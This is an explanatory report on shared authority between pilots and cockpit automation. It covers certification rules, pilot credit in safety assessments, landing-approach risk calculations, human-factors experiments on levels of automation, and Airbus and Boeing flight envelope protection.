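# Shared authority between pilots and automation: the safety and certification gap at intermediate levels of assistance

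## Who decides in the cockpit, and how certification counts the pilot

In aviation, shared authority means that a pilot and an automatic system can both act on the aircraft, and one may be able to overrule the other. It lies between devices that only advise the crew, such as a stall warning, and aircraft that fly with nobody able to intervene. Much of an airliner's automation falls within this range. The autopilot steers to a heading the pilot has set, the flight-control computers on many aircraft types limit some of the pilot's commands, and the crew can switch off much of this equipment, but not all of it.

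A regulator must certify such a design before an airline may fly passengers in it, and that approval depends partly on assumptions about people. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems* (Alves, Bhatt and colleagues, 2018), a study by Honeywell and SRI International for NASA, describes current safety assurance as relying on a predictable transfer of authority from an automatic function to a human. When conventional automation meets a condition beyond its certified capability, such as disagreement among too many sensors, it disconnects and the pilots have to handle the situation. Whether they can depends on what they have at that moment, and describing that requires separate names for three things that people often treat as one.

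### Authority, responsibility and ability

Authority is the power, built into a system or given by rule, to act or to overrule another's action. Responsibility is the duty to secure an outcome and answer for it. Ability is having the information, time, skill and physical means to do something.

In *Accountability for AI Enabled Systems used in Critical Decision-making*, a set of slides from NASA's Langley Research Center, Lacher (2024) similarly distinguishes authority as power from responsibility as obligation. He treats accountability as a separate concept that applies only to humans and human organisations. In his scheme, a machine may have authority and even an obligation to perform a function, but it cannot be held accountable. This report defines responsibility to include accountability, so only people can be responsible.

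An automatic landing in fog shows how authority, responsibility and ability can be separated. The captain cannot see the runway. The autopilot is following two radio beams from the ground, and a fault in the ground equipment has shifted one of them, so the aircraft is heading for the grass beside the runway. The captain has the authority to disconnect the autopilot with one button or, with another, to command a go-around, the climb away for a second attempt. The captain also has responsibility by law, but lacks the ability to recognise the error in time. The needle that shows deviation from the beam sits in the centre because it takes its reading from the same faulty beam, and only seconds remain. The autopilot has authority over the control surfaces and is able to fly the approach, although the faulty beam is leading it to the wrong place, and it has no responsibility for the outcome.

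No one in this scene has broken a rule, and every switch works. The person who must answer for the landing cannot secure it.

### Levels of automation and stages of a task

Engineers have long described the middle ground with a ladder. Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank drew it up at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1978, for undersea vehicles under remote control, and it later spread to aviation. In its usual later wording the ten levels run roughly as follows:

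1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only on request.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
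10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

At levels 1 to 4, the human does the work manually, with varying amounts of advice. Level 5 is management by consent, in which the automation acts only if the human approves. Level 6 is management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the human stops it. If a pilot does not respond because they are busy, confused or unconscious, a level 6 system therefore goes ahead, whereas a level 5 system does nothing.

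At intermediate levels of authority, the automation does more than advise, and the human can still approve, veto, share or take back the action. Level 10 is outside this range. Levels 7 to 9 are harder to classify because they grade how much the human learns after the event, without specifying whether the human can undo it. A level 7 system is intermediate if it has a disconnect switch and effectively autonomous if it doesn't. Alves and colleagues studied a machine that replaces one of two airline pilots. They chose levels 8 and 9 because they considered the problems harder there, but they wanted the remaining pilot to be able to override the machine, so their case still counts as intermediate. They also report that some researchers on self-driving cars consider the human interactions at intermediate levels intractable.

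The ladder has no rung for shared control, where pilot and automation work on the same control task at the same moment and a rule combines their inputs. It also treats a job as one decision, although flying consists of several kinds of work. (Researchers dispute whether levels help designers at all, and the European Union Aviation Safety Agency, EASA, has since drawn up levels of its own for artificial intelligence.)

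Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed the second shortcoming in 2000, in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation*. They divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and carrying out the decision. Each stage can have its own level of automation, from low to high, so the model describes a system with four values, one for each stage.

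An airliner's traffic collision avoidance system interrogates nearby aircraft, predicts their paths, and selects a climb or descent, so automation is high in the first three stages. In most cockpits the pilot then flies the manoeuvre by hand. The fourth stage is therefore manual and the system remains advisory, although operating rules require the pilot to follow its instructions unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. On some Airbus aircraft, the autopilot can fly the same manoeuvre. The sensors and logic are the same, but the fourth stage is automated. Because the pilot can disconnect the autopilot, this arrangement is an intermediate one.

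The classification therefore depends on the last stage of the profile, action. If a human both decides and acts, the automation is only advisory, even when information and analysis are highly automated. Once the automation carries out the action, the arrangement is intermediate as long as the human keeps some control over that action, regardless of who made the decision. An ordinary autopilot holding a selected heading is intermediate because the pilot chooses the heading, the autopilot flies it, and the pilot can take back control. Envelope protection, which keeps an aircraft within limits of speed, angle and load whatever the pilot commands, is also intermediate, although here the pilot decides and acts and the automation limits the result.

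Automation in the early stages can influence a decision even when the crew keeps full authority over it. If the crew sees only the options a computer has selected, the computer has already made part of the choice. Neither the ten levels nor the four stages measure that influence well.

### The final authority of the pilot in command

Regardless of these technical arrangements, section 91.3 of Title 14 of the US Code of Federal Regulations makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the operation of the aircraft and the final authority over it. In an emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may depart from the other operating rules as far as the emergency demands, but must send a written report if the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. In the Standardised European Rules of the Air, SERA.2015 gives the pilot in command final authority over the disposition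 of the aircraft while in command, and SERA.2010 makes that pilot responsible for its operation, whether or not they are handling the controls.

The American rule joins responsibility and authority in one sentence, which is sensible because whoever must answer for a flight should be able to decide about it. Neither text addresses whether the pilot is able to exercise that authority, or requires manufacturers to fit a switch for overriding the automation. Both settle disputes between people, such as a captain and a controller who want different things, so a captain with final legal authority may still have no means of overruling a computer. Lacher describes the authority of today's automation as limited and revocable by the human. That is a fair description of an autopilot, but it fits less well where the flight-control computers impose limits that the pilot cannot exceed in normal operation.

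### How a safety assessment grades a failure

Design rules for large aeroplanes are a separate body of law. The most relevant here is section 25.1309, which covers equipment and systems. Under this section, the more harm a failure would do, the lower its permitted probability. The FAA and EASA versions now largely agree.

An assessment begins with a list of the aircraft's functions. For each function, engineers ask what would happen if it were lost or malfunctioned, with or without a warning to the crew. They call each effect a failure condition and grade it by severity. The figures below come from the regulators' guidance and are averages per flight hour.

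| Failure condition | Typical effect | Permitted probability |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work, well within the crew's capability | About 10⁻³, as a reference value |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, or significantly more work for the crew; some discomfort or injury | 10⁻⁵ |
| Hazardous | Large loss of margin, or a workload so high that nobody can rely on the crew to perform accurately or completely; serious or fatal injury to a few occupants | 10⁻⁷ |
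| Catastrophic | Multiple deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 10⁻⁹, and no single failure may cause it |

The last figure comes from a rough calculation. Past experience suggested that serious accidents from all causes occurred about once per million flight hours, and that aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That gives 10⁻⁷ per hour for systems as a whole. The regulators then assumed that an airliner has about a hundred potentially catastrophic failure conditions and divided the allowance equally among them, which left 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

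Once the grades are settled, the engineers work backwards through a fault tree, a diagram that combines the failure probabilities of components. They multiply the probabilities of components that must both fail to cause the problem, provided that the failures are independent, and add the probabilities of failures that can each cause it alone. If the total is above the permitted figure, the design needs another sensor, another computer or a better monitor. Software has no failure rate of this kind, so the grade instead determines how rigorous its development and testing must be.

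The table's column of effects already includes the crew, because a failure's severity depends partly on what it does to the people who must handle it. Severity also depends on pilot credit, the assumption that the pilot will respond to the failure correctly and in time. Suppose a fault makes an aircraft roll slowly to one side. If the assessment assumes that a pilot will notice within a few seconds and stop the roll, the effect is some extra work, and the failure condition may be classed as major. If it assumes that the pilot will not, the same fault may end in loss of control, which is catastrophic. The permitted probability differs by a factor of ten thousand between these two classifications, even though the hardware is the same. A generous assumption about the pilot can also reduce the number of sensors and the rigour of the software work required.

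The guidance allows such credit only if the crew has a recognisable indication of the trouble and time to respond, and if the response does not require exceptional skill or strength or interfere with other essential tasks. The assessment may then assume that the crew responds correctly. The guidance does not require a probability of crew error, because the regulators do not consider numerical estimates of it feasible. As a result, assessments give component failures probabilities as low as one in a billion but usually treat the pilot as either reliable or absent.

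A newer rule, section 25.1302, addresses crew error directly. It covers equipment that the flight crew uses in normal operation, and it assumes that the pilots are trained and qualified. The controls and displays must be clear and accessible and must make the crew aware of the effects of their actions. The equipment's operationally relevant behaviour must be predictable and unambiguous, and must let the crew intervene in a way that suits the task. As far as practicable, the design must also help the crew manage errors that can reasonably be expected in service. This last requirement does not cover errors that result from poor manual flying skill or malicious intent.

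Section 25.1302 has no table of probabilities, and applicants show compliance largely through analysis, evaluations with pilots, and judgement. It requires designers to expect pilots to make mistakes, while an assessment under 25.1309 may assume that pilots respond correctly, and no calculation connects the two. If a cockpit evaluation finds that pilots are slow to recognise a fault, the engineers should reconsider the severity grade they gave it, but whether they do depends on the people involved.

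### A worked example: Category I and Category III approaches

Guidance for landing in poor visibility is one of the few areas where an analyst has assigned an explicit fraction to the pilot. The instrument landing system uses two radio beams. The localizer guides the aircraft left and right from an antenna that is normally beyond the far end of the runway, and the glide path guides it vertically from an antenna beside the runway. In a Category I approach, the crew or the autopilot follows the beams down to a decision height of 200 feet (60 metres), where the pilot must either see enough to land or go around. In a Category III approach, the aircraft follows the beams to the runway or nearly to it. The National Academies' *The Global Positioning System* (1995) gives the conditions for one variety, Category IIIB, as a cloud ceiling below 50 feet and a visibility of 50 to 200 metres.

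The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency that sets international aviation standards, uses a single limit on fatal landing accidents that covers ground equipment, aircraft and pilot together. The guidance attached to ICAO's *Annex 10* applies this limit to every category, but responsibility for meeting it shifts from resting "more or less completely" on the pilot in Category I to a requirement in Category III that safety be inherent in the whole system.

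*Localization & Mapping Requirements for Level 2+ Autonomous Vehicles* (Reid, Neish and Manning, 2022) quantifies this shift with figures from a 1994 paper on precision approaches by R. J. Kelly and J. M. Davis. The permitted probability of an integrity failure, in which the guidance exceeds its error limits without anyone receiving a warning, is 10⁻⁷ per approach in Category I and 10⁻⁹ in Category III. The pilot misses one fault in four in Category I and every fault in Category III, where there is too little time to intervene.

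A simplified chain shows what the pilot contributes. Let p be the probability of an undetected guidance fault on one approach, m the chance that the pilot misses it, and F the share of resulting accidents that are fatal, which is one in ten in the Category I tree. The risk of a fatal accident from this cause is then

R = F × m × p

For Category I this gives 0.1 × 0.25 × 10⁻⁷, or 2.5 × 10⁻⁹ per approach. Without the pilot, m becomes 1 and, with R and F unchanged, the permitted p falls to 2.5 × 10⁻⁸. The equipment has to be four times better to make up for the loss of a pilot who would have caught three faults in four.

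The actual requirement is a hundred times stricter, though, so the explicit credit accounts for a factor of 4 and leaves a factor of 25 unexplained. Most of that remainder probably reflects a second, larger contribution from the Category I pilot, who stops relying on the beams at 200 feet and lands by eye. An error that grows below that height does little harm if the pilot is already looking at the runway, but in Category III it directly affects the touchdown. Category III tolerances are also tighter. Reid and colleagues list a vertical alert limit, the largest error the system may leave unannounced, of 10 metres for Category I and 5.3 metres for Category III. If this reading is right, the one-in-four figure understates how heavily Category I relies on the pilot.

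Reid and colleagues are inconsistent about this fraction. In one sentence they give the Category I pilot a 25% chance of recognising a fault, but in the caption of their risk tree and a later passage, 25% is the chance of missing it. The second version fits how they use the number. Under the first, m would be 0.75, and removing the pilot would tighten the requirement by only a third.

They wanted to apply the aviation model to cars, and for cars they do cite evidence for the human term, a study in which drivers failed to take over in 37.2% of cases. They rounded this up to 40%. By their calculation, a driving system that fails as often as a human driver, under a supervisor who misses 40% of its failures, is about two and a half times safer than ordinary driving. This holds only if the supervisor stays as attentive over a reliable machine as in the study. That is doubtful, because people who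 monitor automation for long periods tend to lose awareness and skill (the out-of-the-loop problem). Any such model, for a car or a cockpit, is weakest where it assumes that m is constant.

When the pilot's contribution disappears, ground equipment has to replace it. ICAO's guidance describes a transmitter with a separate monitor that shuts off a faulty signal, so that false guidance reaches an aircraft only if both have failed. Where a check of the monitor also serves as a check of the transmitter, the probability of false guidance is

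P = T² ÷ (α₁ α₂ M₁ M₂)

T is the time between checks, and M₁ and M₂ are the mean times between failures of the transmitter and the monitor. 1/α₁ is the share of transmitter failures that produce a false signal, and 1/α₂ is the share of monitor failures that leave the monitor unable to detect a false signal. P is proportional to T², so checks must be ten times as frequent to reduce P a hundredfold, if everything else stays the same. The example for Category III has two continuously operating transmitters, one of them on standby, and redundant monitors that vote. If the monitors reject one transmitter, the installation immediately loses its Category III status.

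ICAO accepts that confirming a probability this small by trial would take unacceptably long, and that only rigorous analysis of the design can predict the signal's integrity. A few thousand hours of operation can measure continuity of service, a separate property that concerns how often the signal drops out.

Regulations still include these requirements. The Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines (CAAP, 2023), whose rules follow Annex 10, requires at least the third of four levels of integrity and continuity for Category II and III beams. Its *Civil Aviation Regulations Air Navigation Services Part 6* (2023) also retains an attachment on deriving such objectives by the risk-tree method.

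Even in Category III, the analysis still includes the pilot, because lost guidance, unlike false guidance, triggers an alert to which the pilot can respond. The *GBAS CAT III L1 Safety Assessment Report*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, covers landings that use satellite signals corrected by a ground station. It includes the case of a pilot who fails to go around after guidance is lost, but downgrades the criticality of the event on the assumption that the pilot does go around. The accompanying requirement refers to the approval that an airline needs under the operating rules. Inside GNSS's *Vision-Integrated Systems for Safety-Critical Aviation Applications* describes the same dependence on the pilot in Category I, where an alert is triggered if jamming or false transmissions interrupt the satellite signal, and the pilot must begin a missed approach.

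## What experiments show about intermediate levels of automation

### Recovery after a failure

A safety assessment that takes credit for the pilot relies on someone who has been monitoring the automation to notice when it fails, work out what is happening and take over. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have tested whether people do this better if they were doing part of the task themselves before the failure.

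Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris made one of the first such comparisons in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Students carried out a navigation task with an expert system, a program that applies stored rules to recommend a decision. The five levels of control ranged from the students deciding alone to the program deciding everything. In between, the program made a recommendation, acted if the student agreed (management by consent), or acted unless the student objected (management by exception). Endsley and Kiris then made the expert system fail and timed the students' decisions without it.

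Participants who understood the situation less well took longer to decide after the failure. Their understanding depended heavily on how much control they had held beforehand, and full automation reduced it more than intermediate levels did. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was a shift from active to passive processing. People choosing a route themselves have to compare the options, but they can watch a program choose on the same screen without doing so.

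Later experiments gave mixed results. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), participants responded faster to a monitoring task when they kept control of a weapon's release than under full automation, which fits the earlier result. But in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), Endsley and David Kaber compared levels of automation in a dynamic control task and found that awareness rose with automation, while recovery after failure was almost unrelated to awareness.

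### Bainbridge's ironies

Twelve years before Endsley and Kiris, Lisanne Bainbridge explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why taking over from automation should be hard. She argued from existing studies rather than an experiment of her own, drawing mainly on process industries such as chemical plants, with some examples from the flight deck. She wrote that designers who consider the operator unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the operator with the tasks they could not work out how to automate, including rescuing the process when the automation fails.

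Manual skill fades without use, especially the fine judgement of how much to move a control and when. An expert who has spent years monitoring may therefore overcorrect like a beginner when taking over, just when the situation probably calls for more skill than usual. Knowledge of how the process behaves also becomes harder to recall if the operator seldom uses it. Operators also need time to build a picture of the current state. Bainbridge noted that some plant operators came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. An operator who has to act at once has very little information to go on.

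Monitoring has its own difficulties. Bainbridge cited vigilance research showing that when very little happens on a display, even highly motivated people cannot watch it effectively for more than about half an hour. An alarm can alert the operator instead, but someone must then notice if the alarm stops working. The operator also has to judge the computer's decisions, even though the company installed the computer because it makes better decisions than the operator. An automatic controller may hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault grows too large, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously.

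Her remedies depended on the time available. Operators can shut down some plants before working out what went wrong, but pilots can't do this with an aircraft in flight. If a failure develops within seconds, she argued, the response has to be automatic. For slower failures, operators can gain time by using responses they have practised in a simulator until they can carry them out with little thought. The most reliable automation may require the most training, because it gives operators the least practice.

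In a simple model, the risk for a landing is R = F × m × p, where p is the probability of an undetected guidance fault and m is the chance that the pilot misses it. If Bainbridge is right, making the equipment more reliable lowers p but tends to raise m. The change can still improve safety overall. If p falls tenfold while m doubles, the risk falls by a factor of five, so claiming a tenfold reduction would overstate the benefit.

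### The 2014 meta-analysis

In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens, Huiyang Li and Dietrich Manzey combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted a design as more automated if it worked at a higher level within one of the four stages of a task, reached a later stage, or covered more stages.

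Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and her colleagues ranked the designs within each experiment, once by degree of automation and once by performance, treating designs as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rank orders. It is +1 if performance always rises as automation increases, −1 if it always falls as automation increases, and 0 if there is no relationship.

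| Measure | Experiments | Average tau | p (one-sided) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 | 0.0005 |
| Performance after the automation fails | 9 | −0.34 | 0.031 |
| Perceived workload | 12 | −0.24 | 0.056 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 | 0.049 |

More automation went with better routine performance, somewhat lower workload, poorer awareness and worse performance after a failure. The four researchers called this the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher trees are, the farther they fall. Each increase in automation seemed to make performance after a failure somewhat worse, and they found no safe middle level. This counts against the hope that Endsley and Kiris had raised.

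The drawbacks of automation seemed to grow most steeply between the second stage, analysing information, and the third, deciding what to do. Six experiments compared designs on either side of that boundary, with an average tau of +0.68 for routine performance and −0.90 for performance after a failure. Onnasch and her colleagues suggested that choosing an action helps people understand and remember the situation. They recommended that people keep at least some part in selecting and carrying out actions where recovery matters.

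The figure of −0.90 is much less secure than it looks, because only two of the six experiments contributed a value for performance after failure (−0.82 and −1.00). Both tested students, and Manzey and Onnasch helped run both. The broader figure of −0.34 is based on nine experiments, and its p-value would be about 0.06 in a two-sided test. Tau also ignores the size of an effect. In an experiment with only two designs, it can only be +1, 0 or −1, so a small but significant difference counts the same as a very large one.

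If the boundary between analysis and decision is real, keeping automation advisory does not by itself avoid the drawback of crossing it. A collision avoidance system that leaves the flying to the pilot counts as advisory, but it goes beyond analyzing information to deciding what should be done.

### Advice that shapes a pilot's decision

Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, studied this kind of advice by asking 30 airline pilots to change a flight's route around bad weather. The pilots came from eight airlines and averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. Each pilot used one of three versions of a planning tool, with ten pilots per version, and all 30 worked through the same four cases.

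With the first version, the pilot sketched a route one waypoint at a time while the computer calculated fuel, time and altitude. The second could also find the shortest route within the pilot's limits on turbulence and precipitation. The third could do all of this and also proposed a route, without being asked, as soon as it detected a problem. The pilot made the final choice in every version.

In the first case, all 30 pilots went north of a line of thunderstorms. In each group with computer-generated routes, nine of the ten pilots accepted the computer's suggestion, which passed fairly close to the storm. Of the ten pilots who sketched their own route, only two chose that path, and six stayed farther north. Layton and colleagues traced the difference to a single waypoint. To draw the next leg, the sketching pilots had to zoom in, and they saw how close the shorter path came to the forecast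 storm. Several then considered that the forecast might be wrong. Most pilots in the other two groups looked at the whole route on a national map and thought it was fine.

Doing the work by hand also had drawbacks. In the second case, four of the ten sketching pilots went south around a storm, into headwinds that three of them had never checked. Their routes used about 3% more fuel and took about eight minutes longer than the northern route, which 19 of the other 20 pilots chose.

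Layton and colleagues built the third case around a weakness in the computer, which treated weather forecasts as certain. The computer recommended an eastern route between two severe thunderstorm cells that could grow and merge. One of the ten pilots in the sketching group chose that route, as did three of the ten who could ask the computer for routes and four of the ten who received the suggestion automatically. These groups are too small to prove that pilots follow bad advice. An exact test comparing one in ten with four in ten gives a p-value of about 0.30, so chance could easily explain the difference.

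Records of what the pilots said and did show that nine of the ten with automatic suggestions examined more than one kind of route in detail, compared with five of the ten who sketched, so they were not accepting the advice blindly. Some plotted the safer western route, rejected it because of moderate turbulence near the end, and went back to the computer's suggestion without examining it as critically. One said afterwards that he would have preferred the western route to the one he had chosen.

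In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* (2001), Nadine Sarter and Beth Schroeder studied advice about icing, under much greater time pressure. Ice on the wing can require the opposite control movements from ice on the tail. They tested a smart icing system, a concept that Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002) describe as using the whole aircraft as an ice sensor by measuring in real time how ice affects its performance and control.

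Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Nine had no aid, nine had a status display that described the icing, and nine had a command display that told them what to do. Both displays helped when the information was correct, but when it was wrong, both groups did worse than the pilots without an aid, especially those with the command display. Pilots can check a description of the icing against what the aircraft is doing, but a command leaves out the diagnosis and so gives them less to check.

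These failures differ from most of those behind the −0.34 in the meta-analysis, where performance after failure meant how well participants worked manually once the automation had broken down completely. Sarter and Schroeder's aid kept working but gave wrong information, as a faulty landing beam does. How people cope with a breakdown is weak evidence of how they cope with false information.

### Consent and exception

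In *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) tested whether management by consent protects against automation errors. Thirty Boeing 757 pilots each flew eight simulated descents while responding to instructions from air traffic control, and each descent contained a different conflict. In some, the controller's instruction combined goals the aircraft could not meet together. In others, the instruction was sound, but the automation was about to carry it out inappropriately.

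The pilots often failed to detect the conflict and so let the automation go ahead. They did worse under time pressure, and worst when the fault lay in how the automation would carry out the instruction. An earlier conference paper, Olson and Sarter (1999), *Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems*, lists the other factors being examined, including whether the pilot saw text or a graphic display, and data-link gating, which lets a pilot transfer a controller's digital message into the flight computer instead of typing it in.

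The automation's own errors were harder to catch, probably because pilots can judge an instruction from their knowledge of flying but must predict the software's behaviour to judge how the computer will execute it. The software may change a speed or altitude that was not part of the instruction. Requiring consent prevents the automation from acting when a pilot does not respond, but it offers much less protection when a busy pilot presses the button without checking the action.

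Under management by exception, the difficulty is deciding when to intervene. Dekker and Woods, in *To Intervene or not to Intervene* (1999), gave controllers, pilots and dispatchers the rules of a proposed air traffic system in which aircraft choose their own paths and the controller steps in only when something goes wrong. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify it, but waiting for better evidence may leave too little time to solve the problem, even though the controller still has the authority to intervene.

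### The dispute over levels

In *Designing automation for human use* (2000), Raja Parasuraman offered the model of types and levels as an objective basis for deciding which functions to automate, and how far. A position paper by Kaber later opened an exchange in the *Journal of Cognitive Engineering and Decision Making* about whether the model can provide such a basis.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, replied that the evidence came mostly from unrepresentative participants and tasks. Most of the 18 experiments in the meta-analysis used students who had practised a laboratory task for a few hours. Jamieson and Skraaning selected the four that did not and added an experiment of their own, unpublished at the time, with licensed nuclear power plant operators. The resulting values of tau show little sign of a general trade-off.

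| Participants and setting | Routine performance | After a failure | Situation awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel new to the task, drone routing | −0.82 | no value | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, futuristic drone scenarios | 0 | no value | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers, medium-fidelity simulator | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots, icing (Sarter and Schroeder) | +1 | no value | no value |
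| Licensed nuclear operators, full-scope simulator | 0 | no value | +1 |

Among the nuclear operators, awareness improved as more of the procedure became automatic, the opposite of what was predicted, and Jamieson and Skraaning report a large effect. The table gives good reason to doubt that results from students transfer to a cockpit or a control room. It is much weaker evidence that experts' performance does not suffer after a failure, because only one of the five experiments has a value for performance after a failure. The earlier claim by Onnasch and her colleagues that their participants' expertise did not alter the trade-off has the same weakness.

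According to Jamieson and Skraaning's account of his paper, Kaber accepted that the experiments disagreed. He attributed this partly to models that were too coarse and too closely tied to individual information processing, and he called for finer levels and more research in realistic settings. In the meantime, he considered levels useful to designers and did not want to discard them without a replacement. He cited the levels of driving automation adopted by SAE International, an engineering standards body, as evidence of their use. *Automation Stages & Levels, 20 Years After* (Wickens, 2017) also defended the approach, arguing that both simpler and more elaborate versions of the trade-off model could meet some of Kaber's concerns.

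Jamieson and Skraaning did not think finer levels would help, because 65 years of imprecise predictions suggested that the concept itself might be at fault. They also thought a theory could be rejected before its critics had a replacement. They pointed out that the SAE scheme leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, which intervene directly in control of the car. They had also found no useful answer in the research on levels to some design questions, such as whether operators should deal with many separate automatic agents or with a single one that represents them all, and which crew member should communicate with it.

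According to a working group that reported to the Federal Aviation Administration in 2013, several airlines had defined levels of automation for their crews as a simple ranking from low to high. With experience, some of them decided that no such order exists. A pilot can use the autopilot without the autothrottle, which controls engine power, or the autothrottle without the autopilot, and neither combination is clearly higher than the other. Those airlines rewrote their policies so that pilots could choose whatever combination suited the situation.

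Another reason a single number is of little use for approving a particular aircraft is that two autopilots on the same level may differ in whether they announce a disconnection, how far out of trim they leave the aircraft and how many seconds the pilot has to respond. The severity of a failure depends on those details. The four stages are more helpful because they show where the pilot stops diagnosing and starts following instructions, but they too describe a type of design rather than a particular one.

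Studies of cars also disagree about whether partial automation changes drivers' workload or makes them look away from the road more, which led Vasta and Biondi (2025) to conduct a meta-analysis, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*. These measures describe attention while the automation is working, not how well a driver takes over when it fails. Drivers also lack an airline pilot's training and have no second pilot.

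### Using the experiments in certification

These studies can help a regulator judge whether a manufacturer has tested its cockpit in the right conditions. If the automation works in every test scenario, the most automated design will usually look best. In three of the four cases in Layton's experiment, every plan the pilots chose was acceptable, whichever version they used. The serious weakness appeared only in the case that the experimenters had designed to defeat the computer. Analysis by the people who built a system is also a poor substitute for testing it on others. The experimenters had failed to foresee the difference in the first case, and admitted that they had overlooked the uncertainty in the weather much as their pilots had.

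Olson and Sarter's results give regulators a reason to question any assessment that counts the pilot's approval as an independent check. If the automation makes the errors that pilots find hardest to see, multiplying the probability of an error by the probability that the pilot approves it underestimates the probability that an error goes uncorrected.

None of the experiments was designed to measure the chance that a pilot misses a failure accurately enough for a safety assessment, and all were too small to do so. If 30 pilots each face one failure and all respond correctly, the upper 95% confidence limit on the chance of a miss is still almost 10%. Showing that the chance is below 1% would take about 300 pilots without a miss. Eleven pilots without a miss would be enough to support the one-in-four figure for a Category I approach, so an ordinary simulator trial could support modest credit.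 However, assessments under section 25.1309 usually assume that the crew responds correctly every time, which no trial could confirm, however large.

The experimental conditions also differ from airline service, and a larger sample would not fix this. Olson and Sarter's pilots met a conflict in every one of eight descents, and Sarter and Schroeder's met ice on all 20 approaches. A pilot who has just seen several problems has reason to expect another, but an airline crew may fly for years before the automation does something seriously wrong. Pilots could therefore be worse at detecting problems in service than in the simulator. Skill loss is even harder to study this way, because the decline that Bainbridge described takes place over a career, and Layton's sessions lasted three hours, about half of which was training.

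## Flight envelope protection at Airbus and Boeing

In the experiments on advice and consent, the pilot had to catch the automation's mistakes, whereas with envelope protection the computers check the pilot's actions. Airbus and Boeing both build it into their fly-by-wire airliners, in which computers turn the pilot's control movements into electrical commands to the control surfaces. In normal operation, an Airbus has hard limits, which the pilot cannot exceed, while a Boeing 777 or 787 has soft limits, which the pilot can exceed by applying more force to the controls.

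Of the flight envelope's limits, both companies worry most about the stall. A wing's lift increases with its angle of attack, the angle at which it meets the oncoming air, up to a critical value. Beyond that, lift falls and the aircraft sinks however hard the pilot pulls back on the controls. To recover, the pilot has to lower the nose, which is hard to bring oneself to do close to the ground.

### Pulling fully back in an Airbus

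Airbus calls the mode with all protections working normal law. ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's report on an A330 accident, lists protections against excessive angle of attack, load, pitch, roll and speed. If a pilot in level flight pulls the sidestick back and keeps pulling, the following happens:

1. At ordinary speeds the stick asks for a load factor, which is lift as a multiple of the aircraft's weight. The nose rises and the aircraft slows.
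2. When the angle of attack reaches a first threshold, the stick begins to set the angle of attack directly, and the computers stop trimming the nose upwards. If the pilot lets go now, the aircraft returns to the threshold angle.
3. A little further on, a function called alpha floor advances the engines to full thrust.
4. With the stick against its rear stop, the angle of attack settles at a maximum just below the stall. The pilot can hold it there and still turn.

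Once the stick is fully back, pulling harder has no effect. The protection depends on working sensors and computers. After certain failures, the system drops to alternate law, which lacks the hard stall limit. This happened on Air France Flight 447 in 2009. After further failures, the system drops to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick directly.

### Pulling fully back in a Boeing 777 or 787

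A Boeing pilot uses a conventional control column, and the system generates the forces the pilot feels through it. As the aircraft slows below its minimum manoeuvring speed, the computers block nose-up trim, so the pilot has to keep pulling to stay that slow. The force needed then rises well above that of an ordinary out-of-trim condition. If the autothrottle is armed, it engages and adds thrust. Closer to the stall, a motor shakes the column. A pilot who keeps pulling despite this can still stall the aircraft.

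Bank protection works in a similar way. Beyond about 35 degrees, the control wheel pushes back towards a shallower angle, but the pilot can overpower it. The pilot can also use a switch on the overhead panel to disconnect the primary flight computers and take direct control.

### The case for each

Airbus's best argument is that, in the first seconds of an emergency, its pilots can get nearly all the lift the wing can give without having to judge where the limit is. When a terrain warning sounds, an Airbus pilot pulls the stick fully back, selects full thrust and holds the stick there. A Boeing pilot selects full thrust, raises the nose to about 20 degrees and, if the ground is still close, keeps pulling until the stick shaker is about to warn of a stall, then tries to stay at that point.

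Captain Chesley Sullenberger landed an A320 on the Hudson River in 2009 with no engine thrust, and he had the stick fully back at the end. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the protections let him do this without risk of a stall. But it also found that a damping feature in the control laws had weakened the aircraft's response to his stick in the last seconds, so the aircraft did not reach the full angle of attack nominally available.

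Boeing's case starts from the pilot's responsibility. *The Challenge of Regulation in an Age of Advanced Automation*, a 2019 British government article, summarises the company's philosophy: automation should assist pilots, not replace them, and the pilot has final authority. It also asks whether Boeing had kept to this on the 737 MAX, whose MCAS function could push the nose down on false data. In *Top-Level Automation*, Rosenkrans (2012) quotes Mike Carriker, a Boeing chief pilot, who wanted to build resilience by giving "the pilot the same capability as the automatic system". Carriker was talking about flying by hand when the automation drops out, but the reasoning also applies to flight envelope limits, because designers cannot foresee every emergency and a pilot may need to do something they ruled out.

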